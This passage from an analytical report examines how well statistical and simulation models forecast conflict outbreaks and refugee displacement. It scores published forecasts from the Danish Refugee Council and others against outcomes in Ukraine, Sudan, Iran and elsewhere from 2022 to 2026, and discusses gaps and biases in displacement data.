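Forecasting where a war will spread is easier than forecasting that one will start in a peaceful country. Mueller and Rauh (2021) call the second task the hard problem in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. They define a hard case as a country that has had no battle deaths for at least ten years, and an outbreak as the first month with any battle death after a month without one.

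By this definition, their data contain 2,112 outbreaks, almost 90% of which came within two years of the previous conflict. Just after fighting stops, the chance that it resumes the next month is close to 40%. That monthly risk falls to about 0.2% after ten peaceful years. A model can therefore get an excellent score by forecasting that recent wars will restart.

Mueller and Rauh trained random forests on conflict history, on the topics of over four million newspaper articles, or on both. They made a new forecast for every month from February 2005 to August 2020 and re-estimated the news topics each time, so that no forecast used later articles. They scored the forecasts on all cases and again on the hard cases alone. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

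| Inputs | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all cases, the news seems to add nothing to conflict history, but in the hard cases history is no better than chance and all the skill comes from the news. Scoring the hard cases separately takes almost no work, and without that score a reader would conclude that the history model was excellent. It is also fair to the forecaster, because anyone can check in advance whether a country has had ten years without battle deaths and so counts as a hard case.

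As with UNHCR's country model, an area of 0.79 can still produce many false alarms, and the problem is worse here because outbreaks are so rare. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an agency that caught half of the outbreaks would get roughly 127 false warnings for each correct one. Many of the outbreaks would also be too small to matter for displacement, since a single death in a terrorist attack counts as an outbreak.

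News articles are less helpful for a simulation like Flee, which needs forecasts of which towns will have fighting. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) points out that news articles mostly concern national events and give limited coverage of local developments. The strongest predictors for small areas are past conflict deaths. Von der Maase's neural network uses only these, so it has little information about an area when neither that area nor its neighbours have had any violence.

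### Results from the VIEWS challenge

The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge is a more recent test of how well researchers can forecast conflict deaths. Conflictology, one of its benchmarks, uses a country's recent death counts as the range of possible outcomes, so it assigns essentially no probability to a new war in a country with no recent deaths.

In February 2025, partway through the year the teams had to forecast, PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that helps to run VIEWS, reported that Conflictology was leading for both countries and small grid cells. Conflictology can't forecast a new war, but it was ahead of teams that used news data, neural networks and large sets of predictors. Two statistical models were close behind it for countries. These interim rankings covered only some of the months, so the order could have changed by the end.

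The more complex models may still have learned something useful. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that was emerging as the nearest rival for grid cells. In hindcasts for 2018 to 2023, its tree-based models beat benchmarks based on conflict history with very few exceptions. The differences were small in absolute terms because less than 0.4% of the monthly observations had any deaths, but a simulation suggested that they reflected sizable improvements in areas affected by conflict. The entry then trailed a simple benchmark in live forecasting, which shows why prospective tests are needed, although a few months of live results may also be bad luck.

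Mittermaier and colleagues also ranked the models country by country. The benchmarks did better in countries without violence, and the new models clearly did better in country-years with some violence. The second result is less useful because nobody knows in advance which countries will have violence. Even a model that forecast deaths everywhere would score better if country-years without violence were dropped. Mueller and Rauh's hard cases avoid this problem because they are selected using only past information.

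Mittermaier and colleagues conclude from earlier research that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when fighting will start. A displacement forecast may therefore give planners a reasonable list of countries to watch, but not the month to send tents.

VIEWS is using its conflict forecasts to help forecast how many people will need aid. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report on the project, says these models were still under development and might end up less ambitious than planned. It also describes a newer Canadian challenge on conflict deaths, which has ten teams and is due to end in 2026.

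### Combining the two uncertainties

Uncertainty about whether a war starts combines with uncertainty about how many people flee. For example, suppose a country has a 4% chance of war next year and, if war comes, a good simulation gives equal chances of 200,000 and 1,000,000 refugees.

| Outcome | Probability | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 96% | 0 |
| War with a smaller exodus | 2% | 200,000 |
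| War with a larger exodus | 2% | 1,000,000 |

The conditional average is 600,000, and the unconditional average is 4% of that, or 24,000, which is not close to any possible outcome. The most likely number is zero. A central 90% range would run from zero to zero, because the 5th and 95th percentiles both fall within the 96% probability of zero.

The variance, a standard measure of spread, has two parts:

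Variance = pσ² + p(1 − p)μ²

Here p is the chance of war, μ is the average number of refugees if war comes, and σ is the standard deviation of that number, which is 400,000 in this example. The first part comes from not knowing how many will flee, and the second from not knowing whether war will start. Together they give a standard deviation of about 142,000. If the simulation always gave the right number for a war, say 600,000, the first part would vanish, but the standard deviation would fall only to about 118,000, because most of the uncertainty is about whether war will start.

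The chance of war is a rough estimate. If it is between 1% and 8%, the unconditional average could be anywhere from 6,000 to 48,000 people, even with a perfect simulation.

The conditional forecast may still be more useful for preparing a particular site. If 30% of the refugees would go to one border camp, that camp would need 60,000 to 300,000 places in a war. A camp built for the unconditional average of 7,200 places would be far too small in a war and much larger than needed otherwise.

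Conditional and unconditional forecasts also need different tests. Researchers can test a conditional forecast on past wars by supplying data on the actual fighting, as Suleimenova and colleagues did. To test an unconditional forecast, they have to use only information that was available beforehand, and the score has to include countries where no conflict broke out. A good result on the conditional test is not evidence that a model can forecast displacement without data on the actual fighting.

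### Do rules transfer better than patterns?

Advocates of simulation argue that general rules should work better in a new war than patterns learned from old ones. People everywhere tend to leave dangerous places and prefer nearer refuges, but the link between food prices and flight, for example, may differ greatly between Yemen and Ukraine. Huynh and Basu suggested something similar after their work on Syria and Yemen.

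Flee provides some support for this, since the same untuned parameter values gave useful forecasts of destinations in three wars with different causes. A modeller can also close a border or open a camp in the simulation and see how arrivals change, even if the records contain no similar event. A model trained on past flows usually can't do this well.

But the evidence covers a narrow range of wars. All four were in sub-Saharan Africa, and the tests covered refugees who travelled by road and registered at camps or other known sites in neighbouring countries. Even in these wars, Flee underestimated how many refugees went to Niamey and Brazzaville, perhaps because large cities attract refugees in ways that its rules ignore. Suleimenova and colleagues also left out religion and ethnicity, which could affect where people feel safe, because they found no reliable local data. In a war where most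 people leave by train and stay with relatives, the road network and the list of camps would be a poor basis for predicting where they go.

The rules are also less independent of the test wars than they were in 2017. Xue and colleagues found that adding movement rules reduced the error in most cases, but they tested the new rules on wars whose outcomes Flee's developers had known for years. Groen, Bell and colleagues, who include Flee's developers, wrote that making accurate and robust models that others can widely reuse is "scientifically very challenging".

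None of these studies compared Flee with a statistical model of destinations trained on other wars. Such a model could use the same distances, populations and borders, and might do just as well. The claim that rules transfer better is plausible for destinations, but it remains unproven until someone tests both on a war that neither group of modelers has seen.

The claim hardly applies to the number of refugees or the start of the war, because Flee has no rules for either. Xue and colleagues' version forecasts fighting with a random forest, a statistical model trained on each area's recent history. That model has the least to learn from in a country that has been at peace.

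## Published forecasts and the wars of 2022 to 2026

Most published scores for displacement models come from hindcasts, which developers produce after they know the outcomes. The Danish Refugee Council also publishes prospective forecasts early each year from Foresight, its national-level model, so anyone can later compare them with the outcomes. Since 2022, several new wars and the first fall in world displacement in a decade have tested these forecasts.

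### Ukraine in 2022

The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2022* predicted that the number of displaced people from 26 countries would rise by 2.9 million in 2022 and by another 3.9 million in 2023. Fewer than 50,000 of those 6.8 million would be in Europe.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By the end of the year an estimated 13.8 million Ukrainians were displaced, 5.9 million inside the country and 7.9 million abroad. Foresight had forecast 940,000. The shortfall for Ukraine alone was more than four times the increase the Council had forecast for all 26 countries.

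Foresight had almost no skill for Ukraine, however many people were already displaced there before 2022. If there had been none, persistence would have been wrong by 13.8 million and Foresight's skill would have been 7%. Years of fighting in the east had already displaced people, so its actual skill was lower, and it was negative if more than 940,000 people were already displaced.

In its 2023 edition, the Danish Refugee Council listed its largest misses for 2022 alongside its most accurate forecasts:

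| | Forecast for end of 2022 | Estimated outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 940,000 | 13.8 million | −93% |
| Myanmar | 2.0 million | 2.8 million | −29% |
| Somalia | 3.9 million | 4.7 million | −17% |
| Mali | 651,000 | 675,000 | −4% |
| Yemen | 4.63 million | 4.60 million | +1% |
| Honduras | 552,000 | 523,000 | +6% |

All three large misses were underestimates. The one for Somalia may be partly due to definitions, because Foresight covers only displacement caused by conflict, and more than a million Somalis fled drought that year. Myanmar is a clearer failure, because the number of IDPs there rose by more than a million in 2022 and the forecast missed most of that rise.

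Foresight's next edition, in March 2023, reflected the war in Ukraine. It forecast 13.1 million displaced Ukrainians at the end of that year and 13.7 million at the end of 2024. On the page where planners download the forecasts, the Danish Refugee Council says the forecasts for 2022 and 2023 did not take the war into account. This presumably refers to the forecasts it issued in 2022, since the later ones are plainly based on the wartime total.

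Simply repeating the latest figure would have caught up as fast as the new edition did. The new edition added a forecast that the total would fall by about 750,000 in 2023 as people went home and then rise again, although the Council warned that the number could go up or down significantly.

Wycoff and co-authors (2023) started after the invasion and used social-media and conflict data to forecast how many refugees would leave Ukraine. They had an easier task than Foresight because they already knew that a war was under way. But according to the Council, most of the refugees left in March 2022, before any model could have had two months of wartime data. After that, such a model can still help forecast how quickly flight slows and whether a new offensive will set off another wave.

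The method also depends on people being online. In June 2025 a telecommunications blackout made it hard to estimate how many people had fled Tehran, and a model that relied on social media would have lost much of its data just when agencies needed it.

### Sudan in 2023

The Council published its 2023 edition in March, a few weeks before war broke out in Sudan. The Council estimated that 4.70 million Sudanese were displaced at the end of 2022 and forecast 4.78 million for the end of 2023. UNHCR (2024) put the actual number at 10.8 million. Foresight's forecast was therefore 6.02 million too low, and a persistence forecast would have been 6.10 million too low, so Foresight's skill was 1%.

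The edition did not highlight Sudan as a country to watch. Sudan's forecast increase was the 14th largest of the 26 countries, behind those of Cameroon and Colombia. The two-year forecast was no better, with 4.78 million people displaced at the end of 2024. By early 2025 the war had displaced 12.6 million, according to Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* (2025).

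The other forecasts in that edition help to explain the failure. Half of them were within about 4% of the country's latest total, and the largest predicted change was a 23% rise for Libya. The actual rise in displacement from Sudan was 130%. A model whose forecasts stay so close to the latest figure will usually be about as accurate as persistence, and will fail about as badly when a war starts.

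Adding up the countries makes the forecast look better than it was. The Council started from an estimated total of 95 million and forecast a rise of 1.9 million in 2023. A year later it estimated the total at 101 million, as CSR.dk's *New Report* shows. That is a rise of about 6 million, which gives Foresight a skill of about a third over persistence. But displacement from Sudan alone rose by 6.1 million. If the two totals cover the same countries, displacement from the other 25 hardly changed overall, whereas Foresight had forecast a rise of 1.8 million for them. That overestimate cancelled part of the much larger underestimate for Sudan.

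Scoring even the forecasts that the Council published in advance takes some care. The text of the 2023 edition forecasts a rise of more than 190,000 in displacement from Ethiopia that year, but the table at the end shows a fall of about 120,000. That difference roughly equals the gap between the 1.9 million in the summary and the table's total of 1.6 million.

The next edition, in March 2024, forecast a rise of 3.7 million displaced people that year, mainly from Sudan, Myanmar and Burkina Faso. Foresight's forecasts had again taken one edition to include a new war, this time eleven months after it began. The mid-year updates could not have included it sooner, because they use data only up to the previous December. A war that starts in the spring is therefore missing from the forecasts until the following year, by which time agencies have already counted millions of displaced people.

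### The fall in 2025

In March 2025 the Council forecast that displacement would rise by 4.2 million that year, its largest forecast increase since 2021, and by another 2.5 million in 2026. Sudan accounted for 2.1 million of the predicted two-year increase. The Star's *Global displacement to rise by 6.7 million people* (2025) gives 1.4 million for Myanmar.

The number of displaced people worldwide fell instead, from 123.2 million at the end of 2024 to 117.8 million a year later, according to UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026). Because the Council's forecast covers only 27 countries, the comparison below adds the forecast increase to the world total and assumes no change elsewhere.

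| | Total for end of 2025 | Error | Error as a share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 117.8 million | | |
| Persistence | 123.2 million | 5.4 million | 4.6% |
| Council's forecast increase | 127.4 million | 9.6 million | 8.1% |

On these figures, Foresight's skill over persistence was −78%. *Forcibly displaced to surge by 6.7 mln in 2025-2026*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the Council was using a world total of 122.6 million at the time. Starting from that total lowers the skill to −88%.

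The difference in coverage is very unlikely to change this result. Foresight would have beaten persistence only if displacement from its 27 countries had risen by more than 2.1 million. Since the world total fell by 5.4 million, displacement from all other countries would then have had to fall by more than 7.5 million. Those countries accounted for 8.6 million displaced people, about 7% of the world total, so more than 85% of those people would have had to go home in one year.

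Foresight looks better against a trend forecast. Between 2015 and 2022, displacement from the Council's original 26 countries grew by about 6.7 million a year. Extending that growth to 2025 would have given an error of about 12.1 million, and Foresight's skill over that forecast would have been about 21%. After ten years of growth, most methods that learn from the past would have forecast another rise, and persistence had the smaller error only because it never forecasts change.

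The forecast for Sudan wrongly predicted a rise in displacement in 2025. The number of IDPs fell by 2.4 million that year, while about 950,000 people fled abroad and about 650,000 refugees returned, so the total number of displaced people probably fell by about 2.1 million. For the two-year forecast to come true, that total would have to rise by some 4.2 million in 2026, but by spring the number of IDPs had fallen by another 200,000.

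The forecast for Myanmar was probably right about the direction but too high. In 2025 there were 573,000 movements inside the country and about 415,000 returns, and host countries newly recorded about 165,000 people as having fled abroad. Even if every movement was by a different person, this adds only about 320,000 to the total. Some of the refugees had arrived in earlier years but registered in Bangladesh only in 2025. The total would have to rise much faster in 2026 to reach the forecast of 1.4 million.

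### What the 4.2 million meant

Foresight forecasts the net change in the number of people displaced at year-end, after accounting for returns. Readers could easily have misunderstood this, because the Council's secretary general described the two-year figure of 6.7 million as "families forced to flee their homes", and news reports called it new displacement.

New flight and the change in the stock of displaced people differed greatly in 2025. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports that almost 5.4 million people fled across borders that year, and IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) counts a record 32.3 million movements inside countries because of conflict. The forecast of 4.2 million was 9.6 million too high for the change in the stock, but it would have been far too low as a forecast of new flight.

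Agencies also cannot tell from a single net figure what they have to prepare for. A rise of 4.2 million could mean that 5 million people flee and 800,000 return, or that 15 million flee and 10.8 million return. In the second case, agencies would need far more tents and would have to help millions of people rebuild their homes.

### Returns as a structural break

Returns rose by half in 2025, to 14.7 million. They accounted for large falls in displacement in four places, for quite different reasons:

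| | Returns in 2025 | Change in the number of displaced people | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 3.6 million | 2.4 million fewer IDPs | Large-scale fighting eased around Khartoum and in Al Jazirah |
| DR Congo | 3.6 million | 1.9 million fewer IDPs | The armed group M23 dismantled displacement sites |
| Syria | 3.3 million | 1.4 million fewer IDPs | The Assad government fell in December 2024 |
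| Afghanistan | 2.0 million | 2.1 million fewer refugees | Iran and Pakistan adopted restrictive policies towards Afghans |

These falls add up to 7.8 million, more than the fall in the world total, so all other displacement must have risen by about 2.4 million. The Council was right to expect more displacement in much of the world. But the 2025 edition had named Syria and Afghanistan, two of the places where displacement fell most, among its hot spots.

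It would be hard for Foresight to predict any of the four falls. For Afghanistan, the cause was outside the country. About 1.4 million refugees returned from Iran and 560,000 from Pakistan, and most said they had little or no choice. Foresight uses data only from the country that people fled, so a change of policy in Tehran or Islamabad doesn't affect its forecasts.

In DR Congo, the number of internally displaced people fell in a very violent year. A model that had learned from earlier years that more violence means more displaced people would have wrongly predicted a rise, even with perfect forecasts of the fighting.

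Syria's government fell only weeks before the data ended. Most of Foresight's indicators are annual, so the 2024 figures almost entirely reflect conditions under the old government. A human planner writing in March 2025 knew that the government had fallen and could at least have considered that many displaced people might return.

Each of these was a structural break, and the records contain few examples to learn from. Refugee returns in 2025 were the second highest since UNHCR's records began in 1965, and Foresight's training data start only in 1995. The model can forecast a fall, and the table in the 2023 edition shows one for six of the 26 countries, but the largest, for Ukraine, was only 5%.

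The jump in returns explains only about half of the error for 2025. Returns rose by about 4.9 million, from about 9.8 million in 2024. If they had stayed at that level and nothing else had changed, the world total would have fallen by about 0.5 million and the Council's forecast would still have been 4.7 million too high. Some of the remaining error may come from missing or outdated counts, and some from forecasting too much new displacement.

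Forecasting returns separately would probably help, because they have different causes from flight. Surveys of refugees' intentions could help forecast returns after a ceasefire. In a survey of Ukrainian refugees that the Council cites, 24% wanted to return after waiting for a while, 48% planned to return when the war ended and 8% did not plan to return. Such surveys would be less useful for Afghans in Iran, whose return in 2025 depended mainly on the authorities.

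### Iran in June 2025

Iran is the clearest recent test of whether forecasts work in a new place, because it had no earlier conflict displacement on record. Between 13 and 24 June 2025, Israeli evacuation orders and American warnings led most of Tehran's population to leave. About six million people went to the province of Mazandaran and four million to Gilan, both on the Caspian Sea. This was the largest conflict displacement IDMC has recorded over such a short time, and it made up almost a third of all movements caused by conflict worldwide that year.

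None of the main systems had issued a forecast to compare with this outcome. Foresight didn't cover Iran, and UNHCR's country model forecasts only displacement abroad. This gap in coverage is not evidence of how accurate either model would have been for Iranian IDPs.

A forecast of Iran's year-end stock of displaced people would not have been a good test either. IDMC's figure stayed at zero despite the ten million movements, so a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous year's figure, would have been exactly right.

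Short evacuations barely affect stocks because the average number of people living in displacement depends on how long they stay away as well as how many leave:

Average stock = number of movements per year × average time away, in years

Ten million people who are away for 12 days add about 330,000 to the average number of displaced people for the year, and nothing to the number on 31 December unless some are still away then. One million people who flee in January and cannot return add almost a million to the average and a full million to the year-end figure.

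Palestine recorded 2.8 million movements in 2025, little more than a quarter of Iran's number, but two million people there were still displaced at the end of the year. The number of people displaced at year-end is a reasonable guide to how many need long-term housing and income. But for an evacuation like Tehran's, agencies need to know how many people will be on the road next week, which an annual forecast can't show.

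The gap in the records also affects future models. If someone added Iran to a model trained on year-end stocks, the data for 2025 would show a war, large air attacks and no change in the number of IDPs. The model would learn from this example that such attacks displace nobody.

### Countries outside the forecasts

Iran was the largest omission but not the only one. The Danish Refugee Council lists 26 countries in its 2026 edition. Of the ten countries with the most conflict movements in 2025, four are not on that list:

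| | Conflict movements in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Iran | 10,000,000 |
| Haiti | 977,000 |
| Cambodia | 821,000 |
| Thailand | 633,000 |

Together, these four had 12.4 million movements, or 38% of the world total. Yet the Council's 27 countries in the 2025 edition accounted for 93% of the world's displaced people. The 93% counts everyone living in displacement, most of whom fled in earlier years, so a list can cover nearly all displaced people and still leave out a large share of new flight.

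Choosing countries by their existing stock of displaced people also makes it likely that a new war will break out in a country outside the list. Cambodia and Thailand had renewed fighting along their border in 2025. The number of countries with displacement from international conflicts rose from six in 2024 to 13 in 2025, and such conflicts can start in countries with very few displaced people.

Covering more countries would not be enough by itself. Foresight would have had no useful data on past conflict displacement in Iran, and its forecasts for Ukraine and Sudan failed even though it covered both countries and both already had displaced people. But a published forecast for every country would at least let researchers count the misses and false alarms.

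### The Middle East war of 2026

The Council's 2026 edition, published in April, forecast that displacement would rise by 4.2 million by the end of 2027, according to Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027*. The forecast used data only to the end of 2025, so it left out the Middle East war that had begun in late February, and its list of countries includes neither Iran nor Lebanon. The Council said it had excluded the war. This disclosure made the forecast less misleading, but it didn't make it more useful to the people fleeing the war.

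UNHCR estimated that up to 3.2 million people were temporarily displaced inside Iran at the end of March 2026. UNHCR's *With 7 in 10 refugees living in long-term displacement* (2026) estimates that Lebanon had one million IDPs by mid-May. Together these estimates total up to 4.2 million, the same as the increase the Council had forecast over two years for all 26 countries combined. The total is not directly comparable with that forecast, though, because many of these people may return before the end of the year.

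Ceasefires followed in April, but Israeli operations and evacuation orders continued in Lebanon, and UNHCR considered prolonged displacement likely. The year-end stocks for 2026 will include only people still displaced in December, so, as with the twelve-day war, they will not measure how many had to leave.

UNHCR's estimate of the world total had hardly changed by the end of April, at 117 to 118 million. A persistence forecast of the total was therefore still accurate two months into a war that had displaced millions. Returns partly explain this. By mid-May about 550,000 Syrians and 680,000 Afghans had gone back to their countries in 2026, many reportedly because their places of refuge had become unsafe. The war was displacing Iranians and Lebanese while reducing the number of Syrian and Afghan refugees, a link that a model can't represent if it treats each country separately.

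The 2026 edition adjusted to the previous year's returns. In the 2025 edition, Sudan and Myanmar accounted for about 3.5 million people, more than half of the forecast two-year increase. In the 2026 edition, they accounted for about one million, or a quarter of the increase. The forecasts had similarly changed one edition after the outbreaks in Ukraine and Sudan.

### No forecast, a missed surge or a missed return

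The forecasting failures since 2022 fall into three groups that need different remedies. The Council had no forecast for Iran or Lebanon. It had forecasts for Ukraine in 2022 and Sudan in 2023, but they missed the surges in displacement. In 2025 it forecast rising displacement and missed the returns to Sudan, Syria, DR Congo and Afghanistan.

Average percentage errors treat these failures very differently. A country without a forecast adds nothing to the average, so ten million movements in Iran leave the Council's published accuracy unchanged. The other two failures do count, but by very unequal amounts. Lebanon had one of each kind in quick succession, and the table shows how a persistence forecast would have scored:

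| | Persistence forecast | Actual IDPs | Error in people | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, after returns | 985,000 | 64,000 | 921,000 | 1,439% |
| Mid-May 2026, after the surge | 64,000 | 1,000,000 | 936,000 | 94% |

The two errors involve almost the same number of people, but the missed return counts about 15 times as much. For an agency, the missed surge is usually worse, because people who have just fled need food and shelter within days.

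Failing to predict that people will return can still do serious harm. In 2025 many Syrians went back to areas with destroyed housing and little water or electricity. An agency that had planned for rising displacement would have had its staff and supplies in the wrong places, and less reason to start repairs in the towns people were returning to.

Models with better conflict data might miss fewer surges, but they would not have predicted Iran's and Pakistan's policies towards Afghan refugees. Better data on host countries might have helped them forecast the resulting returns to Afghanistan, but not the displacement in Sudan when war broke out in April 2023. Neither kind of data would produce a forecast for a country that the modellers had not included.

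## What the historical record leaves out

Every war since 2022 has added to the data on displacement. Longer records help models forecast displacement in crises that last for years, but they help much less when a war first breaks out, because observers record the start of a war worst and many of the later figures are missing, revised or estimated. The causes of flight also change, so even accurate records of old wars can lead to wrong forecasts for new ones.

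### Missing and outdated counts

At the end of 2025, 73% of the countries with people internally displaced by conflict had incomplete or outdated figures, according to IDMC. In about half of the countries, the latest assessment came from earlier in the year, and in about a fifth, nobody had made one in 2025. The latest for Ethiopia was from August 2024, and for Afghanistan, from July 2023.

Even a count from the same year can miss a surge. Mozambique's last full assessment of 2025 was in March, but fighting between September and November caused more than 235,000 movements. The year-end figure is therefore probably too low, and a model that correctly forecast the surge could score badly against it.

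In 2025, data became scarcer in 15% of the countries that IDMC monitors, three times the share in 2024, partly because donors cut funding. Of the 26 countries that IOM assessed in 2024, 19 had fewer assessments in 2025, and 11 of those had none. IDMC warns that lost or changed sources may partly explain the year's recorded fall in displacement in some places.

The rules for filling these gaps affect what a model learns. If IDMC has no recent data, no substitute such as counts of destroyed homes and no confirmation from partners, it generally assumes that people have found a lasting solution within a year of the last reliable update. If partners confirm the old figure, as they did for Ethiopia and Afghanistan, IDMC keeps it. When a survey ends, the data can therefore appear to show a mass return or an unchanged number of displaced people.

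### When the counting changes

The clearest recent example is Lebanon, where the number of Palestine refugees fell from 486,300 to 228,300 during 2025. UNHCR attributes the decrease to a change in reporting by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, which had counted everyone registered in the country and switched to counting those it found living there. In a table of yearly totals, 258,000 people appear to have left Lebanon, which is plausible for a year of Israeli military operations. A persistence forecast would have been 113% too high, and a model could have beaten it only by predicting the change in method.

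A change in how refugees are counted can also look like an exodus. UNHCR (2025) reports that Iran hosts about 773,000 refugees with official refugee cards, but 3.8 million refugees and people in similar situations overall. Most of the difference is 2.6 million Afghans who were added to the total after the government registered them in a 2022 headcount. The headcount shows that they were in Iran, but not when they arrived. A model trained on changes in the total would treat them all as having fled in one year, soon after the Taliban took power in August 2021. It could then greatly overestimate how many people flee when a government falls.

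LatinNews' *COLOMBIA* (2025) reports that IDMC's count of internally displaced people in Colombia rose by 43% in 2024, to 7.3 million, and calls this a surge. The increase was about 2.2 million, but IDMC recorded only 388,000 new movements that year, according to *Forced displacement*, a page from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). At least 1.8 million of the increase therefore didn't come from movements recorded that year, and the most likely explanation is a change in sources or method.

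Sometimes the violence and the way displacement is monitored change in the same year. In Niger, recorded movements caused by conflict rose by 66% in 2025, to 166,000. Insecurity spread along the borders that year, but monitors also improved their coverage in two regions. A modeller can mark the year as unreliable, but can't work out how many of the extra 66,000 movements the old system would have missed.

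Displacement counts also differ by source. For the end of 2025, IDMC counts 68.7 million people internally displaced by conflict, while UNHCR counts 64.2 million. This 4.5 million gap is almost as large as the 4.9 million fall IDMC recorded over the year. A dataset that switched from one source to the other would contain a false change of about the size of the gap.

### Why onsets are the least recorded

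Agencies usually begin regular monitoring after a crisis has started, because they need the figures to deliver aid and have little reason to pay for monthly surveys in a peaceful province. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, IDMC compiled mainly annual national figures before 2022. It moved to timely figures for each province after M23 resumed its rebellion in November 2021. M23 had briefly captured Goma in 2012, but IDMC's detailed series begins too late to show how people fled.

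This selection can badly distort a model's estimate of risk. Suppose political tension rises in 100 countries, four of them go to war, and agencies monitor only those four. Every country in the data then has displacement, although the true risk of war was 4%. The model also can't learn what distinguished the four from the other 96. Ten more years of monitoring in the same four countries would add thousands of observations without fixing either problem.

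A modeller can enter zeros for the other 96 countries, but a zero may only mean that nobody was counting, as in Somalia. This may also be true of the zeros that make up most of the observations in UNHCR's African grid.

Monitoring can also get worse as violence increases. IDMC reports that about 409,000 people were displaced in Mali at the end of 2025, but this figure excludes regions too dangerous to reach. In Haiti, criminal violence caused record displacement that year, but budget cuts reduced IOM's assessments from four to three. Methods that assume figures are missing at random tend to underestimate displacement in such places.

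### Counting wars instead of rows

A dataset can be very large and still contain few new wars. For example, an invented dataset might cover six countries, each with 20 provinces, every month for five years. Two countries stay at peace, two were at war before the data began, and war breaks out in the other two. Each new war spreads to 12 provinces.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Monthly observations | 7,200 |
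| Provinces where displacement begins | 24 |
| New wars | 2 |

The 24 provincial onsets are not 24 independent examples, because those in the same war share the same armies, causes and timing. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number:

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of onsets, m is the number in each war, and ρ measures how alike the onsets within a war are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 24 onsets provide as much information as about 2.4 independent ones if ρ is 0.8, or 7.5 if ρ is 0.2.

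Another five years of data would double the observations to 14,400 but add no onsets unless a new war broke out. Replacing monthly figures with daily ones would multiply the observations by about 30 and also add no onsets.

Having so few wars also makes a test inconclusive. If a model forecasts both outbreaks in a test with only two, its recall is 100%, but a model that catches only 22% of new wars would also forecast both about 5% of the time. Ten correct forecasts out of ten would be much better evidence, because a model would need a recall of about 74% to have the same 5% chance of getting all ten right.

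The size of displacement is just as concentrated. Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for 61% of all conflict movements in 2025. A model trained to minimise squared error in the number of people displaced would depend heavily on those two cases, one of which was the evacuation of Tehran.

### Targets that are themselves estimates

Where counts are missing, modellers often train on estimates. Some of the monthly refugee flows behind UNHCR's country model are nowcasts, meaning estimates of recent movements for which official figures are not yet available. Scoring a forecast against a nowcast leaves out part of the error:

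Forecast − truth = (forecast − nowcast) + (nowcast − truth)

When a forecast is scored against a nowcast, the score measures only the gap between the two estimates and misses any error in the nowcast itself. Suppose 10,000 people flee a new war, but a nowcasting model estimates 20,000 from reports of violence. A forecast of 19,000 is then only 5% below the nowcast, but 90% above the true number. If the forecast also relies on conflict data, the two models will tend to make the same mistakes, so close agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The problem is probably worst at the onset of a conflict, when the nowcasting model has the least local data to correct its estimates. Modellers can reduce the problem by scoring forecasts again once registrations come in, and by reporting results separately for months with actual counts.

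Estimated targets can also cover whole decades. *Deep learning four decades of human migration* (Gaskin and Abel, 2025) estimates yearly migration between 230 countries and regions since 1990. Its neural network uses 18 inputs, including income, trade, conflict deaths and refugee numbers, and carries information forward from earlier years. The resulting table has no gaps, which makes it attractive as training data.

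Official migration figures are inconsistent enough to need modelling. In 2005 Germany recorded 160,000 arrivals from Poland, while Poland recorded only 12,300 departures to Germany. But some of the figures that Gaskin and Abel trained their network to match are themselves estimates. Many of the European flows come from a statistical model that reconciles conflicting national records, and flows for many other countries come from an analysis of Facebook users' locations.

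Gaskin and Abel withheld 20% of the routes between countries, then compared the network's estimates with the figures for those routes. The correlation was 80%, against 95% for the routes used in training. The network can therefore largely reproduce such figures for routes it was not trained on, but the test doesn't measure how accurate the figures themselves are. Where they are wrong, a more accurate network would score lower. In a separate comparison with recorded flows, mostly for Western countries, the network clearly beat older methods of estimating migration. Its estimated uncertainty is among the highest in sub-Saharan Africa, where better data is needed most.

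Training a displacement forecast on the reconstruction would raise two further problems. First, the network learned partly from changes in migrant stocks over intervals of about five years, so its estimate for 2021 depends on the stock in 2024, and using that estimate in a hindcast for 2022 would leak later data into the test. Second, a forecasting model that used the same data on conflict and refugees could score well just by learning how the network calculates its estimates.

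Gaskin and Abel hope that future models can represent "new conflicts in previously peaceful areas". In their network, conflict and refugee data had the least influence of any input, although this is an average over all migration, most of which is unrelated to war. Their reconstruction looks useful for studying long-term migration between countries with poor records, but it provides little evidence about how people flee in the first weeks of a war.

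### Relationships that change

Even a complete and accurate record can become out of date. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a well-known model from 2010 that forecast political instability. The model's most important predictor was a country's political institutions, and the risk was highest in partial democracies split into hostile factions. The model was most accurate for 1995–2004, the period its developers had held out to test it, and relatively poor in later years.

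Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s, which broke out in autocracies, don't explain the whole decline. They found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Displacement is a different outcome, so its causes may be more stable. But the 2010 model lost accuracy even though its developers had followed good practice and tested it on held-out years, and a displacement model that did well on 2015–2022 could too.

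When the relationship between attacks and displacement changes, adding older data can make a forecast worse. Suppose each recorded attack displaced 100 people during 20 years of village raids, and 400 people in the latest five years, after armies began shelling towns. If attacks were equally common in every year, a model that weighted all 25 years equally would estimate 160 people per attack. Adding 15 earlier years of raids would lower the estimate to about 138, even further from the current 400. Using only the latest five years would remove this bias but leave very few new conflicts to learn from.

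Differences between countries are also a poor guide to changes within them. Gravity models, a common example, predict migration between two countries mainly from their populations, their incomes and the distance between them. Gaskin and Abel cite evidence that such models tend to perform poorly even with many inputs.

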